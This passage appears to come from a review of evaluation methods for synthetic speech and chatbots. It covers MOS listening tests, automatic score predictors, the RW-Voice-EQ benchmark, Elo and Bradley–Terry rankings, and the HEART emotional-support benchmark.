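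The instructions to listeners matter just as much. Takagi and colleagues asked for a single score covering both sound quality and correct intonation. Rahman asks listeners to rate naturalness "regardless of any content errors or mispronunciations". A clip with the stress in the wrong place would lose points in Takagi's Japanese test but might lose none in Rahman's Pashto test, although both papers would report the result as a MOS for naturalness. Cooper and colleagues add that researchers often write "naturalness" when they used different words in their question to listeners.

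Listeners also respond to qualities that have little to do with whether speech is human. Loudness affects ratings, so researchers should equalise the volume. Takagi and colleagues also used existing recordings of 20 professional speakers reading the same sentences. Speakers who took longer got lower scores (a correlation of −0.52), and those with more varied pitch got higher ones (0.48). All the speakers were human, so the ratings must partly reflect whose delivery listeners liked.

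Cooper and colleagues want every paper to report the number of listeners, the number of clips per system, the number of ratings per clip, the exact question listeners were asked, the scale and the statistical test. In *Position*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for reform of speech evaluation and find that many studies still omit basic details, such as whether listeners rated naturalness or overall quality.

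### The ceiling effect

A ceiling effect occurs when scores crowd together near the highest value that a test allows. In speech tests that value is usually the score of real speech, wherever it falls on the scale. The six best systems in the TTSDS2 study show the effect:

| | MOS (1 to 5) | CMOS against real speech (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 3.70 | 0.00 |
| E2-TTS | 3.41 | −0.23 |
| Vevo | 3.36 | 0.08 |
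| F5-TTS | 3.33 | −0.34 |
| MaskGCT | 3.28 | −0.17 |
| FishSpeech | 3.24 | −0.43 |
| TorToiSe | 3.22 | −0.57 |

The MOS values for the six systems differ by at most 0.19, with margins of about 0.15 either way, so they are almost useless for choosing between the systems. The CMOS values differ by up to 0.65, with margins of about 0.2. Listeners noticed a clear difference between TorToiSe and a real recording when they heard the two together, but the scores they gave each one separately barely reflected it.

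Vevo scored 0.34 below real speech on MOS but 0.08 above it in direct comparison. The second figure has a margin of ±0.18, so Vevo's true score in that comparison could be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.26. This result does not establish that Vevo beat real speech or that the two are equal. Cooper and colleagues warn that finding no difference supports a claim of equivalence only if the test was rigorous enough to detect a difference.

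When ratings reach a ceiling, researchers can make the judgement more sensitive or the task harder. More sensitive methods include direct comparisons and the audio Turing test that Yang and colleagues recommend, in which listeners decide whether a clip comes from a person or a machine. Harder tasks can involve difficult sentences, long passages or a specific use. Cooper and colleagues favour testing voices for their intended purpose, and they say the judges of a voice for language learners should include language learners. Making the task harder seems better, because if listeners can hardly distinguish a system from a person on isolated sentences, a more sensitive test of isolated sentences will mostly reveal differences that few users would notice.

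### Software that predicts the score

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so many developers instead predict the mean opinion score (MOS) with software trained on recordings that people have already rated. Cooper and colleagues insist that authors call the result "predicted MOS", because it doesn't come from listeners.

Minixhofer and colleagues compared 16 automatic measures with their listeners' ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the 20 systems in the same order as the listeners and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A popular predictor called UTMOS reached 0.51 on clean audiobook speech, which resembles the material that developers usually test on, but only −0.12 on the YouTube clips and −0.02 on children's speech. Another predictor, NISQA, scored 0.05 on audiobooks and −0.32 on YouTube, where it tended somewhat to rank systems higher when listeners rated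 them lower.

Measures that only check whether two clips sound like the same speaker did much better, with the best two averaging about 0.6, even though nobody designed them to assess naturalness. Perhaps systems that copy a voice accurately also tend to copy what makes it sound human.

The researchers' own measure, also called TTSDS2, had the highest average, at 0.67. It doesn't predict ratings. It extracts features such as pitch, speaking rate and speaker identity from a set of synthetic clips, then calculates how far their distribution is from that of real speech and from that of pure noise. For each feature,

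score = 100 × distance from noise / (distance from real speech + distance from noise)

If the synthetic clips are 9 units from noise and 1 from real speech, they score 90. The team chose the features before comparing the measure with the ratings, so they are less likely to have tailored it to this test. They don't think it can replace listeners. It can fail to detect that a system leaves out words, for instance, and its correlation with the ratings never exceeded 0.8.

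Takagi and colleagues looked for the specific errors that predictors make. Japanese words have a pattern of high and low pitch, and the wrong pattern can change a word's meaning. The researchers used a synthesiser that let them control this pattern, and swapped high and low in some phrases without changing the sound quality. Human scores fell from 4.00 with no swaps to 3.19 when they altered 10–20% of phrases, and to 2.16 when they altered 80–90%. None of the six predictors' scores changed by more than 0.1. UTMOS scored the three sets 3.44, 3.43 and 3.47.

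None of the predictors had been trained on Japanese speech, which may explain part of this failure, though developers routinely use them across languages. They did much better when the team added noise, distortion or heavy compression, and most of them ranked these conditions almost as people did. Among the 20 real speakers, five of the six predictors gave lower scores to higher-pitched voices, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.79, while listeners' scores had almost no relation to pitch (−0.06). A company that relied on these predictors could therefore reject good female voices.

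Predictors like these may be adequate for detecting a crackling or muffled voice, but they are a poor guide to intonation, which conveys sympathy or boredom and is where modern systems differ most. Optimising for an automatic measure can make speech less expressive. Yang and colleagues describe systems trained to minimise the word error rate, the proportion of words that speech-recognition software transcribes incorrectly. Those systems drifted towards a monotone, which is easy to transcribe but dull to listen to.

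### Expressiveness

To score expressiveness, researchers have to tell listeners what the voice should express. Yang and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed list of emotions or scale for their intensity, and that average ratings of emotion often miss subtle differences.

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest attempts so far to score synthetic speech. It comes from Hume AI, which sells voice technology and evaluations of other companies' voices. In the expressiveness tests, raters judged from 1 to 5 how well a clip conveyed an intended emotion or attitude. Sometimes the system had explicit instructions, and sometimes it had to infer the emotion from the text. Other prompts called for sarcasm or a change of emotion in the middle of a sentence.

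The team scored 31 text-to-speech configurations on seven dimensions: expressiveness, acting, voice identity (whether the speaker stays recognisable while whispering or shouting, for example), language stability, reliability in reading items such as drug names and serial numbers, stability over long passages, and acoustic quality. Each system produced three versions of every prompt. At least three people rated each clip without knowing which system had made it. Each rater heard at most ten clips per session, drawn at random from all the systems.

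The text-to-speech tests produced 785,679 ratings, but these are not all independent, because listeners answered about two questions each time they heard a clip. The ratings come from about 392,000 such listens. Three listeners are also far too few to score a single clip precisely. If their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on their average is about 1.1 points either way. The comparisons between systems are credible only because they average over hundreds of clips.

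To allow for strict and generous raters, the team standardised the scores within each test and fitted a mixed-effects model, which gave each system a rater-controlled mean for that test. The score for a dimension is the plain average of the means for its tests. The leaders were:

| Dimension | Leading system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acting and role fit | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.97 |
| Expressiveness | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.64 |
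| Reliability | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.89 |
| Language stability | Inworld TTS-1 Max | 3.55 |
| Long-form stability | Kokoro-82M | 3.54 |
| Voice identity | Fish Audio S2 and Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 3.53 |
| Acoustic quality | Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 3.37 |

No system was in the top five on all seven dimensions. Ayllon and colleagues conclude that naturalness, expressiveness, identity stability and reliability are "largely independent", but their evidence doesn't fully support this. It consists mainly of the different top-five lists, without correlations between the dimensions across all 31 systems. If two dimensions were independent, their top-five lists would share fewer than one system on average (5 × 5 / 31 ≈ 0.8). The lists for expressiveness and reliability share at least three, all of them versions of Google's Gemini. In other dimensions, the leaders' scores are so close that small errors could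 reorder them. For example, the top four for long-form stability scored between 3.50 and 3.54.

Naturalness doesn't have its own score in these results either. Raters answered questions about it within the tests of acting, long passages and acoustic quality, so the study can't show directly that it is independent of expressiveness. It is safer to conclude that the dimensions are distinct, and that a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on another. The team observed, for example, that some systems kept a consistent voice but produced only weak versions of the laughs, gasps and screams in their instructions, so a voice can score well for identity partly because it barely acts.

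The test also used each provider's default voice, whereas the TTSDS2 study had every system imitate the same speakers. Cooper and colleagues warn that when speakers differ between systems, listeners' ratings mix their feelings about the speaker with the quality of the synthesis. Some of the gap between two systems may therefore come from the companies' choice of default voice, which customers can often change in the settings.

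Hume AI has a commercial interest in the result. It sells private evaluations, and one of its blog posts describes a trusted standard for scoring voices as a scarce asset that the company hopes to define. Google's systems lead several of the categories, and in January 2026 Google DeepMind took on Hume AI's chief executive and several engineers under a licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Raters didn't know which system they were hearing, which protects the individual scores from bias but not the choice of tests or how the company combines their results.

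In July, Hume AI argued in *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) that the field should stop collapsing these abilities into a single overall score, but its live leaderboard, *Real World VoiceEQ*, now leads with such a score. It ranks 39 text-to-speech systems, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first at 0.92, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite and ElevenLabs' v4 Turbo, both at 0.91, and ElevenLabs' v4 at 0.90. Hume AI's own model is 32nd at 0.48, so the company hasn't obviously favoured itself.

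The overall score uses two axes, expressivity and reliability, and measures how close each system comes to the best corner of the graph:

score = distance from worst corner / (distance from worst corner + distance from best corner)

The formula rewards balance between the two axes, which run from 0 to 1. A system with 0.9 and 0.6 gets 0.72, while one with 0.75 on both gets 0.75, although their plain averages are equal. The formula has no separate axis for long-form stability, so the overall ranking is a poor guide for choosing a voice to read audiobooks. Kokoro-82M, which led on long-form stability in July, is now 28th overall at 0.54.

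Even the score for one ability can be too broad. In a sample report, Hume AI gives the open system Qwen3-TTS 63.8% overall for following instructions about tone, but 84.9% for authority and only 54.0% for warmth. The warmth score is the relevant one for a system that will talk to distressed people.

### Rating a whole conversation

A voice could read every sentence in the same bright tone and earn high marks for each, but the woman whose father has cancer would find it unbearable within a minute. Tests of single sentences can't detect this problem. The TTSDS2 study used clips of 3 to 30 seconds without their surrounding context, and in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena*, where the public choose between pairs of voices, people can vote after hearing three seconds of each.

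One remedy is to play longer recordings. Ayllon and colleagues asked listeners to rate the naturalness of long readings and say whether the volume, pacing or sound quality had deteriorated between the opening and the later parts. Some systems that did well on short clips drifted into a slightly different voice or lost their rhythm. But long readings are still monologues, so they don't test how a system responds to someone in conversation.

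One team tested 15 configurations of speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a caller and answer aloud, and collected 48,053 ratings. In the naturalness tests, the caller was hostile, in a hurry or on a bad phone line. Listeners rated from 1 to 5 how natural the system's voice sounded. They also answered separate questions about the system's behaviour, such as whether it calmed an urgent caller or steered a hostile one back to the problem.

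A pipeline from the company Deepgram had the most natural voice, scoring 4.27. It transcribes the caller's words, has GPT-4o Mini write an answer and reads it aloud. GPT-Realtime-2, which processes the audio directly, came second (3.74) for responding well when a caller's tone contradicted their words, but it wasn't in the top five for naturalness. A single question about the conversation would have combined these two results.

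Ayllon and colleagues also tested whether systems respond better when they hear the caller. In one kind of scenario the caller says "yes" but sounds frightened or reluctant, and the system gets either the recording or only the transcript. With natural-sounding scenarios, four of the 15 configurations responded better with the audio, ten responded worse and one was unchanged. With scripted scenarios, ten responded better with the audio and five responded worse. Nine configurations changed direction between the two sets, so the benefit of hearing the caller depends heavily on the test material, and a system with a pleasant voice can evidently still miss how the caller feels.

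The callers were recordings, which made the test fair because every system faced the same callers. But the callers couldn't react, interrupt or fall silent in response to what the system said, so the ratings measure the sound of the voice much better than the flow of the conversation. Timing needs its own test, with either live users or altered recordings like those Zhang and colleagues used.

The sample is also small, because the 3,169 voice naturalness ratings cover only 14 scenarios. More raters would make the scores for those 14 more precise but would not show how the systems handle other scenarios. The standard deviations measure how much a system's average varied between scenarios, such as the bad line, the hostile caller and the urgent one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked third at 4.12, had a standard deviation of 0.36. This is more than twice its distance from the leader, so it could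 easily have come first with a different mix of scenarios.

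## How pairwise votes become Elo ratings

Minixhofer and colleagues point out that direct comparison is particularly useful for finding small differences when ratings of synthetic speech cluster near the top of the scale. Researchers who evaluate chatbots also have people compare replies in pairs, and turn their votes into a ranking.

The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type any question, get answers from two unnamed language models, and vote before learning which models wrote them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for votes instead of scores because it is hard to hold so many different users to one grading standard.

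### The case for comparing

Ana, the generous rater, and Ben, the strict one, both preferred chatbot Y, but chatbot X got the higher average because Ana rated most of its replies. If each had seen X and Y side by side, both would usually have voted for Y, and their votes would not have needed a statistical correction for strictness.

People also seem to be better at comparing than at scoring. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 people each. Some participants gave a numerical answer for each item, and others said which of two items had the larger value. When estimating distances between cities, people who gave numbers put two distances in the wrong order 46% of the time, while those who compared them directly were wrong 17% of the time. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven experiments.

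Unlike distance, though, empathy has no right answer. Of the seven tasks, the one most like judging empathy was probably judging advertising taglines, where the researchers could only count how often people disagreed. The rates were nearly the same, at 29% when people compared taglines and 31% when they scored them.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested a more subjective quality with better controls. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, and each expert both rated and compared the same works. On an index of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when they came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings. The gap tended to be larger for vaguer qualities, such as "artistic conception". Each expert made many more comparisons than ratings, which would favour comparison, but the advantage remained when the researchers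 equalised the numbers.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written to three intended levels of quality. Lawyers who compared two documents picked the intended better one 66.9% of the time, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement. Lawyers who scored documents against a detailed checklist put them in the right order only 54.2% of the time and took a median of 4.7 minutes. However, the better documents were usually longer. After a follow-up test that reversed which document was longer, the researchers estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage of pairwise comparison over guessing.

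Speech researchers have found less of a difference between rating and comparison. Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues reused recordings from an old Blizzard Challenge in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs* (2024). They concluded that rating tests, pairwise tests and tests in which listeners pick the best and worst of several clips were about equally valid. Comparison probably makes judges more consistent, but the benefit varies a lot by task, and consistent judges may be responding to the same irrelevant feature.

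### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players. It assumes that each player has a strength, and that the odds of one beating another are the ratio of their strengths. If A is one and a half times as strong as B, A's odds are 1.5 to 1, which means A should win 60% of the time.

Ratios are awkward to read in a league table, so the system converts them into differences by taking logarithms. A player's rating is 400 × log10(strength), plus any constant. Under this convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Turning the odds back into a probability gives A's expected score, written E:

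E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the gap between them matters:

| Rating gap | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A 10-point lead on a leaderboard is therefore almost nothing, since about 51 people in 100 would choose the leader and 49 the runner-up.

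After each vote, the system updates the rating:

new rating = R + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one vote can move a rating. Suppose two chatbots both have 1000 points, so E is 0.5 for each. If K is 32, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and the loser drops 16. If K is 4, the winner gains only 2.

On average, the update does not change accurate ratings. When K is 32, a chatbot expected to win 60% of its votes gains 12.8 points for a win and loses 19.2 for a loss. If it wins six of ten votes, its gains and losses both total 76.8 points.

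### Why the order of votes matters

Elo expected chess players to improve and decline, so his formula gives recent games more weight. This is a problem for chatbots because the order of the votes affects their ratings. Suppose chatbots X and Y start with equal ratings and each win five of ten votes. If X wins the first five and Y wins the last five, with K at 32, Y finishes 50 points ahead. If the order is reversed, X finishes 50 points ahead. With K at 4, the final gap is only about 1 point.

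A vote's influence fades quickly when K is large. Between two evenly matched systems that only face each other, a vote loses half its effect after about 7 more votes if K is 32, and after about 60 if K is 4. A small K gives steadier ratings, but new systems need many votes to reach an accurate rating.

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 votes between two systems and then reshuffled them. When each system won about half the votes, either could rank first depending on the order, and large values of K made the ranking more sensitive to order. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 reshuffles made them stable.

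Many evaluators now average Elo ratings over random orderings of the votes. *Style Over Substance* (2023) used a K-factor of 32 and averaged over 10,000 orderings. Averaging doesn't always produce stable rankings. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) reports that some models' ranks depended on whether K was 3 or 5, and that a couple of models' ranks were unstable under reshuffling.

### Fitting all the votes at once

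Chatbot Arena's operators originally computed sequential Elo ratings on 1,000 reshufflings of their votes, but they abandoned the method in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the blog post that announced the change, gives two reasons. The website already has every vote, so it doesn't need to update ratings as results come in, as a chess federation does. And a fixed language model doesn't improve with practice, so old votes are as informative as new ones.

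They replaced it with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for the probability of a win but gives each system one fixed strength and estimates all the strengths together:

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The fitting method is maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula gives the probability of each vote that people actually cast. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole set of votes, and the best strengths are those that make it as large as possible. In practice, researchers add up the logarithms:

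log-likelihood = sum over all votes of log(probability of the vote that occurred)

The order of the votes makes no difference to a sum.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Nobody has compared A with C. *RankJudge* (2026) sets out a standard procedure for finding the strengths. Every system starts with a strength of 1. In each round, a system's new strength is its total number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where each opponent contributes

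number of votes between them / (own current strength + opponent's current strength)

In the first round, A has 60 wins, and its only opponent contributes 100 / (1 + 1) = 50, so A's new strength is 60 / 50 = 1.2. The strengths then settle:

| Round | A | B | C | Gap between A and B, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 50 |
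| 3 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 60 |
| Final | 1.46 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 70 |

A ends up 1.5 times as strong as B, and B 1.5 times as strong as C. Each of these ratios corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points. A is therefore 2.25 times as strong as C, and the model predicts that A would beat C 2.25 / 3.25 = 69% of the time.

If the researchers then collected 100 votes between A and C, and A won only 60, no set of strengths would fit all three results exactly. The best fit would put neighbours about 47 points apart, which predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time, and A beats C 63% of the time. The fitted strengths always reproduce each system's total number of wins. A's expected total, for example, is 57 + 63 = 120, the number it won.

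The assumption that a model's strength is fixed is questionable when a company can change the model without notice. LMSYS therefore began listing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 separately, and was surprised to find that the March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152.

### How precise a rating is

The result of 60 votes out of 100 gives a gap of 70 points, but a different hundred people might have split 55–45 or 65–35. The usual 95% margin of error on 60% is

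1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096

so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50.4% to 69.6%. In Elo terms, the gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 144 points. The lower end is close enough to zero for the choice of method to matter. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which Cooper and colleagues list among suitable methods for pairwise tests, runs from about −2 to 144, so it doesn't quite rule out a tie.

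With 600 wins in 1,000 votes, the first method gives an interval of 49 to 93 points. Small gaps take far more votes to confirm. Researchers would need about 4,600 votes between the two systems to show that a 10-point lead is real, even if the observed share of wins matched the prediction exactly.

Predictions about pairs that nobody has compared are less certain because the errors accumulate. In the example, the gap between A and C is 141 points, with an interval of about 43 to 239, so A's predicted win rate of 69% against C could be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

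With dozens of systems, researchers often use a bootstrap. They draw votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. They fit the model again, repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and report the middle 95% of each system's ratings as an interval. Reshuffling the order of votes doesn't show how much the ratings would vary with a different sample, because every reshuffle contains the same votes. LMSYS found that its earlier intervals, which came from reshuffles, were too wide because they reflected the instability of sequential Elo.

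A bootstrap that draws single votes can also make the intervals too narrow. Suppose ten people cast ten votes each, and each person's votes have a correlation of 0.2 because some people consistently like long replies. The 100 votes then contain about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval for a 60% win rate widens to between 44% and 76%. Researchers should therefore draw whole people, or whole conversations, instead of single votes. *RankJudge* corrects its margins of error in the equivalent way because several judges vote on each pair of conversations, and many of them can misjudge the same ambiguous pair. *MOS vs. AB* (Finkelstein and Clark, 2023) recommends the same kind of correction for listening tests.

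Ranks are even less certain than ratings. Chiang and colleagues work out a system's best plausible rank from the number of other systems whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst plausible rank from the number whose intervals lie entirely below it. In their analysis of 213,576 votes, several models in the middle of the ranking could have placed anywhere from 6th to 18th.

### Ties

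Two polite replies to the woman whose father has cancer may seem equally good, so evaluators have to decide how to handle ties. Some force a choice. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken dialogue that uses sequential Elo with a K of 4, records every comparison as a win or a loss. People with no preference then have to guess or choose based on a minor difference.

The simplest way to allow ties is to count each one as half a win for each system. In the Elo formula, S becomes 0.5. In the Bradley–Terry model, 20 ties count as 10 wins for each system. This is usually adequate for ranking, but it treats 100 ties the same as 50 wins for each system, even though the ties suggest that the replies were indistinguishable and the split wins suggest that people had strong and opposite tastes.

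Other models give ties their own probability. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe two classic ones. In Rao and Kupper's model, people declare a tie when the difference between two systems is below a threshold that they can notice. In Davidson's model, a win for A, a win for B and a tie have probabilities in the proportions

strength of A : strength of B : ν × √(strength of A × strength of B)

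where ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how common ties are. If ν is 1 and the systems are equally strong, each of the three results has a probability of one third. If A is nine times as strong, the proportions are 9 : 1 : 3, so A wins 69% of the time and ties 23% of the time.

Ameli and colleagues found that both models' estimates of how often ties occur in Chatbot Arena's data were off by more than 10%, because a single value of ν doesn't fit every pair of systems. Their version lets the tendency to tie vary between systems, which cut the error about a hundredfold.

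Chatbot Arena also has a "both are bad" button. If researchers count those votes as ties, two terrible answers affect the ratings in the same way as two excellent ones.

### Choosing which systems to compare

Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so 100 votes on each pair would take 19,000 votes. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024), a study of listening tests, identifies the number of votes needed as the main drawback of pairwise tests. It proposes letting software choose the next pairs as votes come in.

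Adaptive pairing works because some votes are more informative than others. A vote's information about the rating gap between two systems is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the first system wins. This is 0.25 when the systems are equal, but 0.0475 when one wins 95% of the time. Measuring the gap with the same precision therefore takes about five times as many votes in the second case.

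Du and colleagues pair systems that have similar ratings. Chiang and colleagues favour the pairs whose intervals would shrink most with one more vote. In a simulation, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all the pairs to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. The saving was small for the ratings themselves, which needed 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

Evaluators can also leave out some pairs. Zhao and colleagues' experts compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category of painting, and a simulation suggested that this would give almost the same ranking as all 1,225 (a rank correlation of 0.986). But the comparisons have to link every system to every other, directly or through other systems. If one group of chatbots is never compared with the rest, the votes can't show which group is better.

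### When preferences run in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a single strength, so if A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, A must be likely to beat C. Real preferences can break this rule, even when every judge is consistent.

Imagine three chatbots that answer the woman with the sick father. One is warm, one is practical and helps with the phone call, and one is brief. Three groups of judges, all the same size, rank them as follows:

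| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Warm | Practical | Brief |
| Group 2 | Practical | Brief | Warm |
| Group 3 | Brief | Warm | Practical |

Warm beats Practical, Practical beats Brief, and Brief beats Warm, each by two groups to one. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, every chatbot wins half its votes, so all three get the same rating. The model predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, although the real splits are all 67–33.

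How often each pair is compared can also decide the winner. If the Warm–Practical pair gets twice as many votes as each of the other two pairs, Warm ends up about 23 points above Brief and 47 above Practical, even though two-thirds of judges prefer Brief to Warm. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to votes on pairs that their system was more likely to pick. Here, that would make the three chatbots' ratings equal again.

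Comparing every chatbot with one fixed baseline is worse, because the ranking then depends on the choice of baseline. If Practical is the baseline, Warm wins 67% of its votes and Brief wins 33%. If Warm is the baseline, Brief clearly wins. Publishing the win rate for every pair alongside the ratings lets readers see circles like this one, in which Warm beats Practical, Practical beats Brief and Brief beats Warm, although a ranking of 50 systems would need 1,225 win rates.

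### Ratings from uncertain judges

Votes from a language model are cheaper than votes from people, but the intervals described so far then leave out an important error, the difference between the model's judgments and people's. They measure only how much the rating would change with more votes from the same judge. On one leaderboard of this kind, Gemini 2.5's win rate fell from 79% to 49% when the judge changed, although the stated margins were only 2 or 2.5 percentage points. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, cite this case and try to produce intervals that include the missing error.

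Eight language models each judged about 25,000 pairs of answers from conversations where people had already voted. They scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, then did so again with the order of the answers swapped to cancel any preference for the first one. The usual method turns these scores into plain wins and losses and fits the Bradley–Terry model. This ranked the 55 systems in roughly the same order as the human votes did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. But it rated strong systems too high and weak ones too low, and its ratings differed from the human ones by 46 points on average.

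Kargi and Salinas blame the conversion to wins and losses, which treats a score of 9 against 8 in the same way as 8 against 2. The judges agreed with people only 53% of the time when the scores were close, and 85% of the time when they differed by more than 4 points. So instead of a whole win, they give A a fraction of one:

A's share of the win = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × score difference))

β is estimated from human votes on the other systems. If β is 0.5 and a judge prefers A by 1.5 points on 75 prompts and B by 1.5 points on the other 25, the usual method puts A 191 Elo points ahead. Sharing the wins puts A 63 Elo points ahead, close to the 70 that a 60–40 human vote would give. Across the eight judges, sharing wins reduced the average error from 45.9 Elo points to 17.9 and hardly changed the ranking.

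They then use conformal prediction, which builds intervals from past errors. For each system with both human and judge ratings, they divide the judge's error by the bootstrap standard error. They choose a multiple of the standard error large enough to cover about 90% of these errors and use it to set the interval for each new system. The typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 under the usual method. The narrower intervals still contained the human rating 92–96% of the time.

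Even the best of these intervals extends about 37 points either way, so it can't separate two systems when people would prefer one over the other by 55% to 45%. The guarantee also assumes that new systems and conversations resemble the old ones. When Kargi and Salinas applied their original multiple to newer Chatbot Arena votes, the intervals contained the human rating only 71% of the time. On French conversations, they contained it 82% of the time. Recalculating the multiple from human votes on the new material brought this back to about 94%. A developer who wants calibrated ratings of empathy would therefore need people's votes on empathy first.

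*JudgeArena* (2026), a toolkit that also uses the judge's degree of confidence, had an average error of 54 points when it estimated the ratings of 20 models from 2,000 comparisons. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 17.9, because *JudgeArena* used far fewer votes and newer conversations.

### What ratings leave out

Adding 500 points to every system's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating of 1100 has no meaning by itself. Researchers fix the scale by setting either one system's rating or the average of all ratings to a chosen value. If the average is 1000 and the only systems are A and B from the earlier example, A has 1035 points and B has 965. If system C joins, 70 points below B, the ratings become 1070, 1000 and 930, so A gains 35 points even though its replies haven't changed.

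For the same reason, a chatbot with 1100 points on one leaderboard isn't necessarily better than one with 1050 on another. If the two leaderboards shared some systems, researchers could use those to align the scales, but only if the judges had also answered the same question about similar conversations.

A rating also can't show that a system is good. If every chatbot in a pool dismisses people's feelings, one of them will still come first, perhaps by 200 points. The votes also don't show why it won, unless the researchers ask people for their reasons, as Du and colleagues do.

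Zhao and colleagues combine the two formats to solve part of this problem. They order the paintings mainly by comparisons, then convert the results to a 1–5 scale, with fixed points set by paintings the experts had rated almost unanimously. They used both Elo and a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, and the two sets of scores differed by 0.16 of a point on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points. A hospital that wants to exclude dismissive chatbots could use the same approach, but it would first need some replies that trained raters agree are dismissive.

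## What pairwise rankings of emotional support and spoken dialogue have found

Researchers can include human replies alongside chatbot replies in a pairwise ranking, which shows which systems judges prefer to people. *HEART* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) did this for emotional support in text, using a benchmark of the same name that tests how well people and language models write the next message to someone in distress.

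The study used 280 unfinished conversations from ESConv, a collection of about 1,300 English chats between crowd workers. In each chat, one worker described a real or plausible stressful situation, and another offered support after a short training in counselling skills. Each of the 280 conversations stops where the first worker reveals distress or asks for help. The study also included 20 "adversarial" conversations, in which a language model had rewritten the distressed person's lines to make them hostile.

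Sixteen language models each wrote one reply to all 300 conversations. Three people also replied to each one, from a pool of 12, which gave 900 human replies. Everyone had to keep to between one and three sentences. The models also had an instruction to acknowledge the person's feelings, while the instructions that Iyer and colleagues list for the human writers ask for a natural, speech-like tone and don't mention feelings. This may have helped the models, because acknowledging feelings is part of what HEART measures. It has five dimensions:

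| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Human alignment | Does the reply sound like something a thoughtful person might say? |
| Empathic responsiveness | Does it acknowledge and validate the person's feelings? |
| Attunement | Does it pick up the details of this situation, or offer generic reassurance? |
| Resonance | Does it move the conversation forward, for instance with a question or a next step? |
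| Task-following | Does it stay within its role, respect safety limits and address what the person wants? |

Of the two replies to the woman whose father has cancer, the one that reads like a sympathy card should score well on empathic responsiveness, and the one that asks about phoning her brother should score well on attunement and resonance.

Human raters read a conversation with two unlabelled replies, chose the one that continued it in the more natural and empathic way, and gave a reason, all without seeing these dimensions. Language-model judges saw the dimensions, picked a winner, and rated its margin from one to five plus signs. Iyer and colleagues count about 42,000 comparisons in all.

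### How people voted

When human raters compared a model's reply with a person's, they preferred the model's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, and called the other 17.4% ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the models won 55.5% of comparisons, a lead of about 38 Elo points. This lead is modest, but it is an average over sixteen models, some of them weak.

Raters agreed with each other 79.5% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.673. These figures are consistent if a tie counted as a third possible answer. With 17.4% ties and the other votes split evenly between the first and second reply, chance agreement is about 0.37, and kappa is (0.795 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or 0.67. Without ties, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa only 0.59. Iyer and colleagues also write that judges could not declare a tie, but that rule probably applied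 only to the language models.

The majority verdict of the language-model judges matched that of the human raters in 78.7% of 1,125 comparisons, almost as often as people matched each other (79.5%). But a majority verdict varies less than one person's, so if the 79.5% describes individual raters, a second panel of people would probably have matched the first more often than the models did.

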